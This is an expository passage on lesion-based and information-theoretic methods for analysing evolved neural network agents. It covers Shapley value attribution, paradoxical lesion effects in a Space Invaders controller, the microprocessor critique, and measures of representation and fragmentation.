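The localisation index also depends on how many idle neurons a network has. If two neurons share a task equally, the index is 0 in a network of two neurons, 0.58 in a network of four and 0.67 in a network of ten. When comparing networks of different sizes, it therefore helps to convert each value into the equivalent number of equal contributors.

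Aharonov-Barki and colleagues applied the algorithm to three evolved foraging agents whose workings they already understood. They tested the predictions on 100 lesion patterns per agent, ranging from slight to almost complete damage.

| Agent | Contributions of the motor units | Localisation | Correlation between predicted and actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor, 10 neurons | Near zero | 0.56 | 0.9999 |
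| Memory based on motor feedback, 10 neurons | Substantial | 0.35 | 0.9922 |
| Memory based on motor feedback, over 20 neurons | Substantial | 0.47 | 0.9967 |

A localisation of 0.56 lies between the values for two and three equal contributors among ten neurons, and 0.35 corresponds to about five. In the larger network, 0.47 corresponds to about four. Foraging in these agents therefore depends on more than one neuron, but only on a minority of them.

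The command neuron had a high contribution in all three agents, as the earlier single lesions had suggested. The motor units' contributions differed between agents. The command neuron did not need signals from the motor units in the agent with a position sensor, but its memory relied on their feedback in the other two. The researchers had lesioned a motor unit by cutting off its signals to the rest of the network while leaving it able to drive its motor. A contribution near zero therefore means that the other neurons did not need those signals, even though the agent still needed the motor to move.

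The near-perfect correlations show that one number per neuron, together with *f*, was enough to predict the effects of combined lesions in these networks. They are less impressive than they look, because telling slight damage from severe damage is easier than ranking lesions of similar size.

### Networks that need more than one number per neuron

Functional contribution analysis, the successor to this algorithm, also chooses contributions by how well they predict the effects of multiple lesions. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) tested it thoroughly on evolved foraging and navigation agents. The contributions were stable, and the predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. The paper also applied the method to individual connections, identified the network's functional backbone, and concluded that single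 lesions may be inadequate even for simple nervous systems.

But Ruppin reported in 2001 that functional contribution analysis could not accurately describe more complex evolved controllers using the contributions of single neurons alone. Precise predictions also required contributions for particular combinations of neurons. He took this as strong evidence that neuroscientists oversimplify when they divide the processing of a task among separate regions.

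The method can fail when a network has two alternative routes. Suppose the agent performs perfectly if neurons A and B are both intact, or if C and D are both intact, and fails otherwise. To predict this with a non-decreasing *f*, each working pair must have a higher total contribution than any combination that fails, such as A and C or B and D. But the contributions of all four neurons add up to 1, so at least one working pair has a total of 1/2 or less, and at least one of the failing pairs A and C or B and D has a total of 1/2 or more. This is true even if some contributions are negative. Therefore, no choice of contributions and non-decreasing *f* can predict all the results.

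Assigning a value to each neuron in this network is difficult because that value depends entirely on whether the neuron's partner is intact. This is true even though both routes are easy to describe and each neuron has a definite role.

### The Shapley value

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis to overcome shortcomings of earlier methods. It treats a network as a coalitional game, in which players can form groups and every group *S* earns an amount *v*(*S*). The players are the neurons, and *v*(*S*) is the performance when the neurons in *S* are intact and all others are lesioned. The Shapley value φ of neuron *i* is the average amount it adds over all *N*! orders of restoration:

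$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

*R* is one order, and *S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the set of neurons that come before *i* in it. Many orders lead to the same set, so a calculation over sets gives the same answer with less work. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses this form:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

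In the sum, *S* runs over every set of neurons that leaves out *i*. The denominator is the number of such sets that are the same size as *S*, so every size of set gets the same total weight. In the three-neuron example, adding A makes a difference only to the set {C}. There are two sets of that size without A, {B} and {C}, so A's value is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as in the table.

The reason for choosing this average over others is that it is the only rule with four properties, as the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953:

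- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the performance of the intact network, if a completely lesioned network scores 0.
- **Symmetry:** two neurons that add the same amount to every set of other neurons have the same value.
- **Null player:** a neuron that never adds anything has a value of 0.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two scores, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two.

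*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies the method to the neurons and connections of an evolved network that plays a game. It compares measuring their contributions to sharing an office's energy bill. Someone who used no energy should pay nothing and the heaviest user should pay most, so equal shares would be simple but unfair.

Additivity is useful for analysing the foraging agents because their fitness is the food they eat minus the poison they eat. A neuron's value for fitness is therefore its value for eating food minus its value for eating poison. Researchers can use these two values to distinguish neurons that help the agent find food from those that help it avoid poison.

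### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation needs the agent's performance under every combination of lesions. This is feasible for ten neurons, which can be lesioned in 3,628,800 different orders but only 1,024 combinations. The hundred connections inside a ten-neuron network have more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, which is too many to test.

A researcher can test a random sample of the orders instead of all of them, restoring the elements in each sampled order and averaging what each element adds. The estimate has no systematic error, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its random error. In the three-neuron example, A adds 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the others, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.37. The standard error of A's estimated value is therefore about 0.037 after 100 random orders and 0.0037 after 10,000. Each order needs only about one test per element,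 so large networks become manageable. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced versions of the method for large networks and used them on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

When experimenters cannot choose their lesions freely, they can train a statistical model on the available results and use it to predict the missing ones. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, did this with older data on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and measured how well the worms moved towards attractive chemicals. With eight pairs, each either destroyed or intact, there were 256 possible combinations, and the data covered 31 of them. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variance in results not used to train it,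 depending on the chemical.

The ASE pair of neurons contributed most for all four chemicals. Another pair, ASH, had a negative Shapley value, so the worms would on average reach the chemicals more successfully without it. Other experiments had linked ASH to avoiding toxic substances. The Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors tend to cancel when many predictions are averaged. Errors that are consistently in one direction would not cancel, and they are hard to rule out when seven eighths of the combinations are missing.

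Researchers have since applied the method to human patients. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* treats 150 brain areas as the players and the rest of the brain as one more player.

### Do two neurons replace each other or depend on each other?

In the network with two alternative routes, the Shapley values of A, B, C and D are all 1/4. They would also be 1/4 if the task needed all four neurons, or if any single one were enough. To tell such cases apart, Kaufman and colleagues describe a measure of interaction between two neurons *i* and *j*:

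$$I_{ij} = \varphi_{(ij)} - \varphi_{i\,\text{without}\,j} - \varphi_{j\,\text{without}\,i}$$

The first term is the value of the pair when the experimenter always lesions and restores the two neurons together, as if they were one. The other terms are each neuron's value when its partner is permanently lesioned. A positive result means the neurons contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and a negative result means their contributions overlap.

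In the three-neuron example, if B is permanently lesioned, the task needs both A and C, so A's value is 1/2. Likewise, B's value is 1/2 when A is lesioned. If A and B count as one neuron, the task needs this neuron and C, so the pair's value is also 1/2. The interaction between A and B is the pair's value minus these two individual values, 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, which correctly indicates that A and B are redundant.

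The interaction between A and C has the opposite sign. A is worth 0 without C, C is worth 1/2 without A, and the two together are worth 1 because they can perform the task without B, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2. In the network with two routes, the interaction is +2/3 between A and B and between C and D, and −1/3 between neurons on different routes. The interactions thus identify the two routes, even though all four neurons have the same Shapley value.

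Pairs are enough in these examples, but larger groups can matter too. Kaufman and colleagues describe a way to write performance as a sum of terms for groups of neurons, where a term counts only if the whole group is intact. If each letter stands for 1 when its neuron is intact and 0 when it is lesioned, the performance of the three-neuron network is

$$v = AC + BC - ABC$$

The last term corrects for counting the same success twice when all three are intact. Dividing each term equally among its members gives the Shapley values again. *A* receives half of the first term and a third of the last, or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The formula for the network with two routes is *AB* + *CD* − *ABCD*, which correctly predicts the effect of every lesion. It contains the kind of combined contributions that Ruppin found missing from functional contribution analysis.

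A network of ten neurons can have 1,023 such terms, too many to interpret. Kaufman and colleagues therefore keep only the largest terms and check how much this reduces accuracy. The result shows which neurons have to work together, but not whether they are directly connected.

### Shapley values in evolved agents

The largest set of results comes from the counting agents of Saggie-Wexler and colleagues, which had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating. The researchers calculated exact Shapley values for 43 successful agents with binary neurons and 94 with spiking neurons, whose voltage can build up over time. Each agent had 1,024 combinations of lesions, so the researchers needed about 140,000 lesioned networks.

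Each lesion replaced a neuron's firing with random firing at the same average rate. This preserves the neuron's average effect on other neurons but destroys the timing of its firing. A neuron that only supplies a steady input would therefore look less important than if it had been silenced.

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues measure how widely the task is spread over the neurons as 1 minus the localisation index. This spread rises with the length of the wait. Across the six waiting periods, the correlation between the average spread and the average fitness that evolution reached was −0.8 for spiking networks and −0.9 for binary ones. They conclude that longer waits need more complex solutions, which are harder to evolve. The correlation alone cannot show that spreading the task over more neurons makes solutions harder to evolve, because there are only six points per type of network and both quantities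 change with the waiting period.

Shapley values also identified the counting circuit of the agent that waited seven steps. The researchers scored counting as the number of items eaten divided by the number of arrivals at food. They estimated each connection's value from a sample of combinations and kept the connections whose values differed significantly from zero. With a 1% threshold and 100 connections, about one useless connection would pass by chance. The step-by-step account of the circuit's activity is much stronger evidence than the statistical test.

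A lesion can also remove one property of a neuron and leave the neuron working, which shows whether that property matters to a behaviour. In the spiking agents, Saggie-Wexler and colleagues removed the stored voltage of different sets of neurons and calculated Shapley values from the results. In an agent that waited five steps, neurons 1, 4, 9 and 10 all contributed significantly to performance, but stored voltage mattered only in neurons 1 and 10. In the agent that waited seven steps, the stored voltage of neuron 7 contributed to counting, while that of neuron 1 helped the agent forage but contributed nothing to counting.

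Other Shapley studies examined agents that tolerate damage, where lesioning one neuron at a time is likely to give misleading results. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of such controllers that found the important neurons, their interactions and the mechanism behind the tolerance.

### The assumptions of the two methods

Functional contribution analysis assumes that performance depends on a single weighted sum of the intact neurons and never falls as that sum rises. Researchers can test this assumption by predicting the effects of new lesions, and it did not hold for Ruppin's more complex controllers. The Shapley value makes no assumption about the form of the relationship, so it is defined for any network, but this also leaves no such assumption to test. Shapley values alone cannot show whether neurons work independently or in complicated combinations, and they cannot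 predict the effect of a new lesion.

Kaufman and colleagues prefer the Shapley value for measuring contributions because it assigns exactly one set of values, while methods that minimise a prediction error may allow several. The three-neuron example supports their argument, since several sets of contributions fitted it perfectly. The argument is weaker on what the values mean, because the four properties were designed for dividing a payment fairly, and a neuroscientist may care more about what a neuron does in a healthy animal than about its fair share.

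Both methods give most of their weight to damaged networks. In a network of ten neurons, the comparison between the intact network and the network without neuron *i* gets only a tenth of the weight in that neuron's Shapley value. Functional contribution analysis minimises an error that counts all 1,024 lesion patterns equally, and about two thirds of those patterns silence between four and six neurons. In the three-neuron example, A's whole value of 1/6 comes from the one order in which A returns after C and before B, even though silencing A doesn't change the agent's behaviour as long as B is intact.

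## Why can lesions give the wrong answer?

Removing a part and measuring the damage can give a misleading answer about whether the part matters. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag describe a small evolved network in which cutting a single connection of a neuron ruined the agent's play, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no harm. They traced the cause.

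### A network that plays Space Invaders

In the Atari game Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and avoids their fire. Fakhar and Hilgetag trained a separate network to compress each frame of 2,679 black or white pixels into six numbers. The controller received the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is travelling. The controller had six output neurons, one for each action.

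The researchers evolved the wiring and weights with NEAT in 32 runs and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. That score was unusually high for this network, which averaged 337 points in later tests. A program that picks actions at random averages 148, and a human averages 1,652. The network played poorly, but it did use what was on the screen, since its average fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the game.

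The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and its input neurons are labelled with negative numbers. To lesion a connection, Fakhar and Hilgetag stopped it from passing signals. To lesion a neuron, they cut all its connections. They tested each single lesion in 512 trials of 16 games.

### Why one connection mattered more than the whole neuron

Removing input neuron −1 or −9 did the most harm of any single-neuron lesion. Removing most other neurons made little difference, and the agent played better without neuron −5 or neuron 4. Neuron 0 appeared unimportant when the researchers removed it, which cut its connection to itself and ten other connections. But when they cut connections one at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most harm.

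Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input from neuron −4 raises its activation, but its inhibitory self-connection lowers it, so the intact network selects other actions. Neuron 4's action, which depends on input from neuron −1, is one of the most frequent.

Without the self-connection, neuron −4 drives neuron 0 up unchecked. The activities of neurons −1 and −4 are negatively correlated, so neuron 4 tends to lose its input when neuron 0's activity is rising. Eventually neuron 0 becomes the most active output, the cannon stops moving and firing, and the score drops sharply. If the connection from −4 is also cut, nothing drives neuron 0 up and the agent plays normally again.

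| Self-connection of neuron 0 | Connection from −4 to 0 | State of neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Driven up but held down | Normal |
| Intact | Cut | Not driven up | Normal |
| Cut | Intact | Overactive | Freezes |
| Cut | Cut | Not driven up | Normal |

Removing the whole neuron has the effect shown in the last row, because it cuts both connections. Evolution added a loop that cancels the unwanted input, although deleting the connection from −4 would have been simpler and the settings made deleting connections slightly more likely than adding them.

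One detail of the published description doesn't fit this account. Fakhar and Hilgetag state that neuron 0 responds to the maximum of its inputs. If this is literally true, cutting the self-connection could not directly raise the neuron's activity, because removing a number from a list never raises the maximum. The account works if the neuron instead adds its inputs, or responds to the largest one regardless of sign. This discrepancy doesn't affect the measured scores.

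Neuroscientists call such a result a paradoxical lesion effect. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague described in cats in 1966. Damage to the visual cortex impaired the cats' response to things they saw, and a second lesion, in the midbrain, partly restored it. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. Living brains also reorganise after an injury, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The weights of the Space Invaders network were fixed, so its recovery after the second cut came from the wiring alone.

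The effect also weakens the double dissociation, a standard argument in neuroscience. If damage to region A impairs speech but not vision, and damage to region B impairs vision but not speech, researchers often conclude that the two regions contribute independently. But each half of the argument rests on a single lesion, and *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites earlier work on how unreliable single and double dissociations can be.

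### What lesions in combination revealed

The four rows of the table show how the Shapley value handles the problem. Normal play scores 1, frozen play scores 0, and both connections start out cut. Restoring the self-connection first leaves the score unchanged at both steps. Restoring the connection from −4 first lowers the score by 1, and restoring the self-connection then raises it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection is worth +1/2 and the connection from −4 is worth −1/2. These values add up to 0 because the agent plays equally well with both connections and with neither. Single lesions would give 1 for the self-connection and 0 for the connection from −4, which would hide the fact that the connection from −4 causes the freezing when the self-connection is cut.

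Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern when they estimated Shapley values for all 51 connections from 1,000 random orders. The self-connection had the highest value. The connection from −1 to 4 had the second highest, because without it neuron 4 loses to other outputs, especially an overactive neuron 0. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value.

They also calculated the interaction between each pair of connections, using the measure from the previous section. In the simplified case, the two connections are together worth 0. The self-connection is worth 0 without the connection from −4, and the connection from −4 is worth −1 without the self-connection, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1. In the real network, this pair had the strongest positive interaction. Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive interaction "net-synergy", but the name is misleading here because the self-connection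 mainly prevents the harm the other connection would do.

They found many other paradoxical pairs, but the evidence for them is weaker. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, and they used only 100 random orders for this analysis. They examined the pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the average. If the interactions were only normally distributed noise, about 58 pairs would still pass that filter. They confirmed the effect by working out its mechanism for only one pair, the one at neuron 0.

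The older Performance Prediction Algorithm can account for some paradoxical effects. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues assumed that performance never rises as the total contribution of the intact elements falls, but contributions can be negative. If the self-connection contributes +0.5 and the connection from −4 contributes −0.5, the frozen network has a total of −0.5 and the other three have totals of 0 or more, so a non-decreasing function of the total fits all four rows.

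The results for whole neurons are harder to interpret. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of all 19 neurons, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to its self-connection. But the single lesion showed that the agent doesn't need the self-connection once neuron 0 is removed, so the neuron's high value must come from networks in which other neurons were lesioned too. The single lesion correctly showed that an otherwise healthy agent can do without neuron 0, but we can't infer from this that nothing inside neuron 0 matters.

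Another measurement gives the single-lesion ranking only weak support. The lesions that most changed the correlations between the neurons' activities also tended to lower the score most, but both measurements came from lesioning the same elements one at a time. The changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values.

### The microprocessor objection

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) makes a broader criticism of lesions. It applies common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked against how it works. Jonas and Kording removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three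 games, and removing any one of 1,565 had no effect. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for some games but not others, so a careless researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialised for that game.

The finding that only one game needs a certain transistor is "grossly misleading", according to Jonas and Kording. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which many programs use. If only Donkey Kong needs a certain transistor, the other two games may not have used its operation while starting up, and a fourth game might use it.

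Lesioning the transistors in combination would not answer this objection. It could reveal backups and paradoxical effects, but it would still give a transistor in an adding circuit a Shapley value for Donkey Kong without describing what the transistor does. Choosing a better task helps more. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues similarly scored counting separately from the rest of foraging, which led them to a circuit they could explain.

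A microprocessor is also an unusually hard case. It runs whatever program is in its memory, so most of the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall is in the software, and Jonas and Kording lesioned only the hardware. An evolved controller has no separate program, and selection has shaped its connections for one task or a few. Lesions can still mislead when an evolved neuron performs a general operation, such as driving one wheel. Jonas and Kording's simulation was also too slow to play the games, so they could check only whether each game started. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes a related point, that losing neurons is more likely to alter an animal's behaviour subtly than to stop it altogether.

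Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this is difficult with neural networks because nobody knows in advance which algorithm a network has found. But easily understood test cases could favour methods that find only the simple mechanisms researchers expect. Fakhar and Hilgetag call their network a "ground-truth model", but although they had access to all its parts, they did not know beforehand what the parts did. Their explanation is convincing mainly because it accounts for the results of cutting either connection, both, or the whole neuron.

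Silencing a neuron tests whether a behaviour needs it. Researchers can also activate the neuron to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The experiments on the command neuron did both. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation of a whole fly brain in which researchers run both tests. Experiments on living flies have confirmed predictions from the simulation.

### Silence or noise?

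The result of a lesion also depends on how the experimenter disables the neuron. Suppose a binary neuron fires in 90% of time steps. Silencing it changes its signal in 90% of steps, while holding it on changes only 10%. Replacing its signal with random firing at the same average rate changes 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of steps, those where the random signal differs from the original. These three lesions could lead to very different estimates of the neuron's contribution.

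"Silencing" a unit can be ambiguous in a network with memory. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, a study of agents trained by reward, distinguishes silencing from lesioning. The researchers lesioned a unit by setting both its output and its stored memory to zero. To silence one, they let the network process its input normally, then altered a copy of the resulting activity.

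Strong lesions can also mislead by putting a network into a state that doesn't occur naturally. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that adding or removing activity may do this to a brain. It can also happen in an evolved controller, for instance when a lesion permanently silences a neuron that normally fires most of the time. The damage to behaviour then partly reflects how the rest of the network reacts to conditions that didn't occur during its evolution.

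Ruppin's group found that the type of lesion strongly affected both the contributions that functional contribution analysis calculated and the accuracy of its predictions. In response, the group introduced informational lesioning, which treats a lesion as a noisy channel between a neuron and the rest of the network. The experimenter controls how much the channel distorts the neuron's signal, from a great deal to almost nothing.

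Predictions became more accurate as the lesions got weaker. Very weak lesions could also reveal an element's long-term effects on the network. As lesion strength approached zero, each element's contribution tended towards a fixed value, which the researchers took to reflect its importance in the normally functioning network. Very weak lesions therefore make the results depend less on an arbitrary choice of damage and keep the agent close to its normal state.

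However, weak lesions can also hide redundancy. In the previous section's network of three neurons, A and B carry the same signal to C, and either is enough. If independent noise corrupts each signal in 1% of time steps, it corrupts both in only 0.01%. As the noise weakens, nearly all the damage comes from corrupting C, and the contributions of A and B approach zero, the same result that single lesions give. Weak noise is therefore better for finding what a healthy agent relies on, while strong lesions to several neurons at once are better for finding backups.

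### A lesioned agent receives different input

When neuron 0 loses its self-connection and the cannon stops, the later frames differ from those of a normal game. Neurons that respond to the screen then change their activity even if the lesion doesn't affect them directly. Similarly, a foraging agent with a damaged motor neuron may never reach the food zone, and its feeding neurons may look faulty because they have nothing to respond to.

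One remedy is to lesion the network only while its input is constant. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues disturbed the counting circuit only while the agent waited on food, so a miscount had to come from inside the network. They replaced a neuron's signal with random firing at the neuron's average rate on food, because its average over the agent's whole life could be quite different.

Another remedy is to record a normal life and calculate how an altered neuron would have responded to the same input. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used this method to compare spiking neurons with binary ones. It keeps the input identical but leaves out the later effects of the altered response. It therefore did not reveal the importance of neuron 7's stored voltage, which became clear only when the researchers removed that voltage and ran the simulation live.

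If the aim is to measure a neuron's total effect on performance, changed input is properly part of the result. For example, a neuron that steers the agent to food contributes to eating. Problems arise when a researcher treats this total as the neuron's direct effect on other neurons, or assumes it would be the same in other situations.

In *Evolutionary autonomous agents and the nature of apraxia*, Borrett, Jin and Kwan (2005) evolved agents to make identical movements in two contexts, one automatic and one symbolic. After lesions to the network, agents lost the movement in the symbolic context but could still make it in the automatic one. This modelled a form of apraxia, a disorder in which patients may be unable to make a movement deliberately although they still make it automatically. A neuron's measured contribution to the movement therefore depends on which contexts the experimenter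 tests. If a lesion also changes how often the agent meets each context, a single score for the agent's whole life combines that change with the lesion's effect on the movement.

### What a contribution leaves out

Even an accurate contribution score doesn't show what an element computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress this about the Shapley value, which they use to decide where to look for a mechanism. The high value of neuron 0's self-connection fits a loop that cancels unwanted input, but it would also fit one that stores a memory of the last shot. The researchers found that the connection suppresses "no action" only by recording the neurons and knowing which action each output stood for. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues also needed recordings to explain the counting circuit.

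Jones and Kording (2019) argue in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* that many neuroscientists want to know how neurons take part in the causal chain from stimulus to behaviour, but that most of their tools are unsuitable for this. A lesion tests whether a neuron affects behaviour, but does not by itself show which stimulus the neuron responds to or how it transforms the signal.

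Later versions of the Shapley analysis replace the single number with a more detailed profile. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) follows each element's contribution over time, and *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit, 2025) extends the method to every part of the output of large trained networks. Such profiles can show when an element matters and which outputs it affects, but they would not show what neuron −4 detects in the compressed picture of the game. To find that out, a researcher has to compare the neuron's activity with what is happening on the screen.

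## Where does an evolved network hold the information it acts on?

Researchers measure what information a neuron holds by recording its activity alongside events in the agent's world and calculating how well one predicts the other. The main measures for evolved networks come from Christoph Adami's group at Michigan State University. The group found that some evolved networks hold a piece of information in a single neuron, while others hold it in the combined state of two or three neurons, none of which carries any of it alone.

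### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. If a variable *X* takes its possible states with probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A sensor that is on in one time step out of six has 0.65 bits, because "off" is usually the right guess. A neuron that never changes has an entropy of 0.

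Mutual information is the entropy that two variables share:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(XY)$$

Here *H*(*XY*) is the entropy of the pair, treated as one variable. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the two sides of a coin. The side facing up and the side facing down each have 1 bit of entropy. The pair has only two possible states, so its entropy is also 1 bit. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so seeing one side is enough to know the other. Two separate coins have four equally likely joint states, so their joint entropy is 2 bits and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

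Most neurons fall between these extremes. If large and small blocks are equally common and a neuron's state matches the size 90% of the time, its state carries 0.53 bits of information about size. Researchers estimate the probabilities by counting how often each state occurs in their recordings. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two variables influences the other.

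### Information that the sensors don't show

A neuron that merely repeats a sensor's signal shares information with the world, but so does the chip in a digital camera. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure that leaves such copies out. Their measure of representation, *R*, is the information that the internal neurons *M* give about the world *E* to an observer who already has the sensor readings *S*:

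$$R = I(E;M\,|\,S) = H(E\,|\,S) - H(E\,|\,S,M)$$

The first term on the right is the observer's uncertainty about the world given the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the states of the internal neurons.

Suppose again that a block is equally often large or small. If a sensor shows the size and a neuron copies it, *R* is 0. If the sensor showed the size earlier and the neuron has kept it, *R* is 1 bit. *R* is also 1 bit if the block is large when the sensor and neuron are both on or both off, and small when only one is on. Neither reveals the size alone, because the meaning of the sensor reading depends on the neuron's state. *R* therefore includes the context a network needs to interpret its input as well as what it has stored.

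Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally towards the agent, which could move left and right. The agent had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings were enough to identify a block, so a successful agent had to combine readings from different moments. The researchers reduced the 1,600 possible states of the world to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this list reflects their own view of what matters.

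The experiment used 200 populations of Markov Brains, in which logic gates update binary neurons, and 200 of more conventional networks, whose neurons add up weighted inputs. Both kinds had ten internal neurons and wiring that could evolve. After 10,000 generations of evolution, 18 Markov Brains had perfect scores, while the best conventional network got 77 of 80 blocks right. Average *R* rose during evolution in both kinds. Among the final Markov Brains, those with a higher *R* tended to score better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the conventional networks showed no significant relation between *R* and score.

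Marstaller and colleagues suggest that logic gates make it easier to form memories, but they did not test this. The difference may also be partly due to how they calculated *R*, because they reduced the conventional neurons' graded values to 0 or 1. They argue that this does not bias *R*, but their argument depends on dividing the values finely. A two-way split can only discard information, so the conventional networks' *R* may be too low.

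In both kinds of network, the internal neurons held more information about the world's state one step earlier than about its present state, and the most about its state two steps earlier. Marstaller and colleagues link this to the task, in which an agent needs at least two time steps to tell which way a block is moving.

### Smeared representations

*R* can also be calculated for one neuron and one fact at a time. In a Markov Brain with a perfect score, Marstaller and colleagues found that some neurons mainly represented one fact and others represented several. They could write this network's logic exactly, as eight formulas, but concluded that an evolved design may remain opaque even when its complete logic is known.

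Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, measured how far information spreads over neurons and how far it mixes within them. They arranged the values of *R* in a table *M*, with a row for each fact (the block's size, location and direction) and a column for each of ten internal neurons. The first measure adds up the overlap between facts within each neuron *n*:

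$$S_N = \sum_{n}\sum_{f<g}\min(M_{fn}, M_{gn})$$

For every pair of facts *f* and *g*, the overlap is the smaller of the two values. A neuron with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size has overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so it adds 0.7 to the total. A neuron that represents only one fact adds nothing. The second measure compares pairs of neurons *n* and *m* that represent the same fact:

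$$S_C = \sum_{f}\sum_{n<m}\min(M_{fn}, M_{fm})$$

Hintze and colleagues used a slightly narrower version of the block-catching task, with 64 trials. They compared Markov Brains with two kinds of network whose neurons are all connected to one another: a plain recurrent network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which has additional memory values and learned rules for updating them. They evolved 400 populations of each kind and analysed the networks with perfect scores.

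| Kind of network | Perfect scores in 400 runs | Smearing, by both measures | Tolerance of sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Brain | 154 | Lowest | Highest |
| LSTM network | 64 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Plain recurrent network | 130 | Highest | Lowest |

In Markov Brains, particular neurons came to represent the block's direction early in evolution and kept that role. In plain recurrent networks, almost all the neurons carried some information about it. In LSTM networks, this information kept shifting between neurons over the generations. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the wiring explains the difference. A mutation to one gate in a Markov Brain affects only the neurons that depend on that gate, whereas a changed weight in a fully connected network can affect all of them. They did not test this explanation, which could be done by evolving plain recurrent networks with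 sparse wiring.

The two measures have weaknesses that make the comparison less certain. Neither adjusts for the total amount of information, so doubling every value in the table doubles the measured smearing. If two neurons each hold a complete copy of the block's size, that information counts as smeared, although either neuron would be enough. If the size is encoded in the combination of two neurons, and neither holds any information about it alone, the table contains only zeros and the measures show no smearing. Such combinations are common in Markov Brains, so these networks could look less smeared than they are.

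Hintze and colleagues measured tolerance of noise by replacing sensor readings with random ones at various rates. They take the results as evidence that smearing makes a network vulnerable to noise. But they fitted their regression line to the averages of only three kinds of network, which also differ in wiring and in how their neurons work. Any of these differences could explain the result.

### Fragmentation

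Bohm and colleagues measure the information in groups of neurons as well as in single ones. They start with a feature *Y*, which can be a correct output, a fact about the world or the later state of a neuron. The fragmentation of *Y* is the size of the smallest set of neurons *S* that supplies at least a fraction θ of the feature's entropy:

$$F_\theta = \min\{\,|S| : I(S;Y) \ge \theta H(Y)\,\}$$

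With θ = 1, the set must predict the feature perfectly. Suppose an output is on only when two neurons are both on, and all four combinations of the two neurons are equally likely. The output's entropy is 0.81 bits, and each neuron alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the output, or 38% of its entropy. The fragmentation is therefore 1 if θ is 0.3 and 2 if θ is 1.

A fragmentation matrix has a row for every feature and a column for every set of neurons. Each entry gives the fraction of the feature's entropy that the set supplies. Eight neurons form 255 non-empty sets, and each further neuron roughly doubles the number. A program can start with the smallest sets and stop at the first sufficient one, but Bohm and colleagues still regard the method as limited to small networks for now. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a different measure, relay information,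 to trained classifiers.

### A memory task with several solutions

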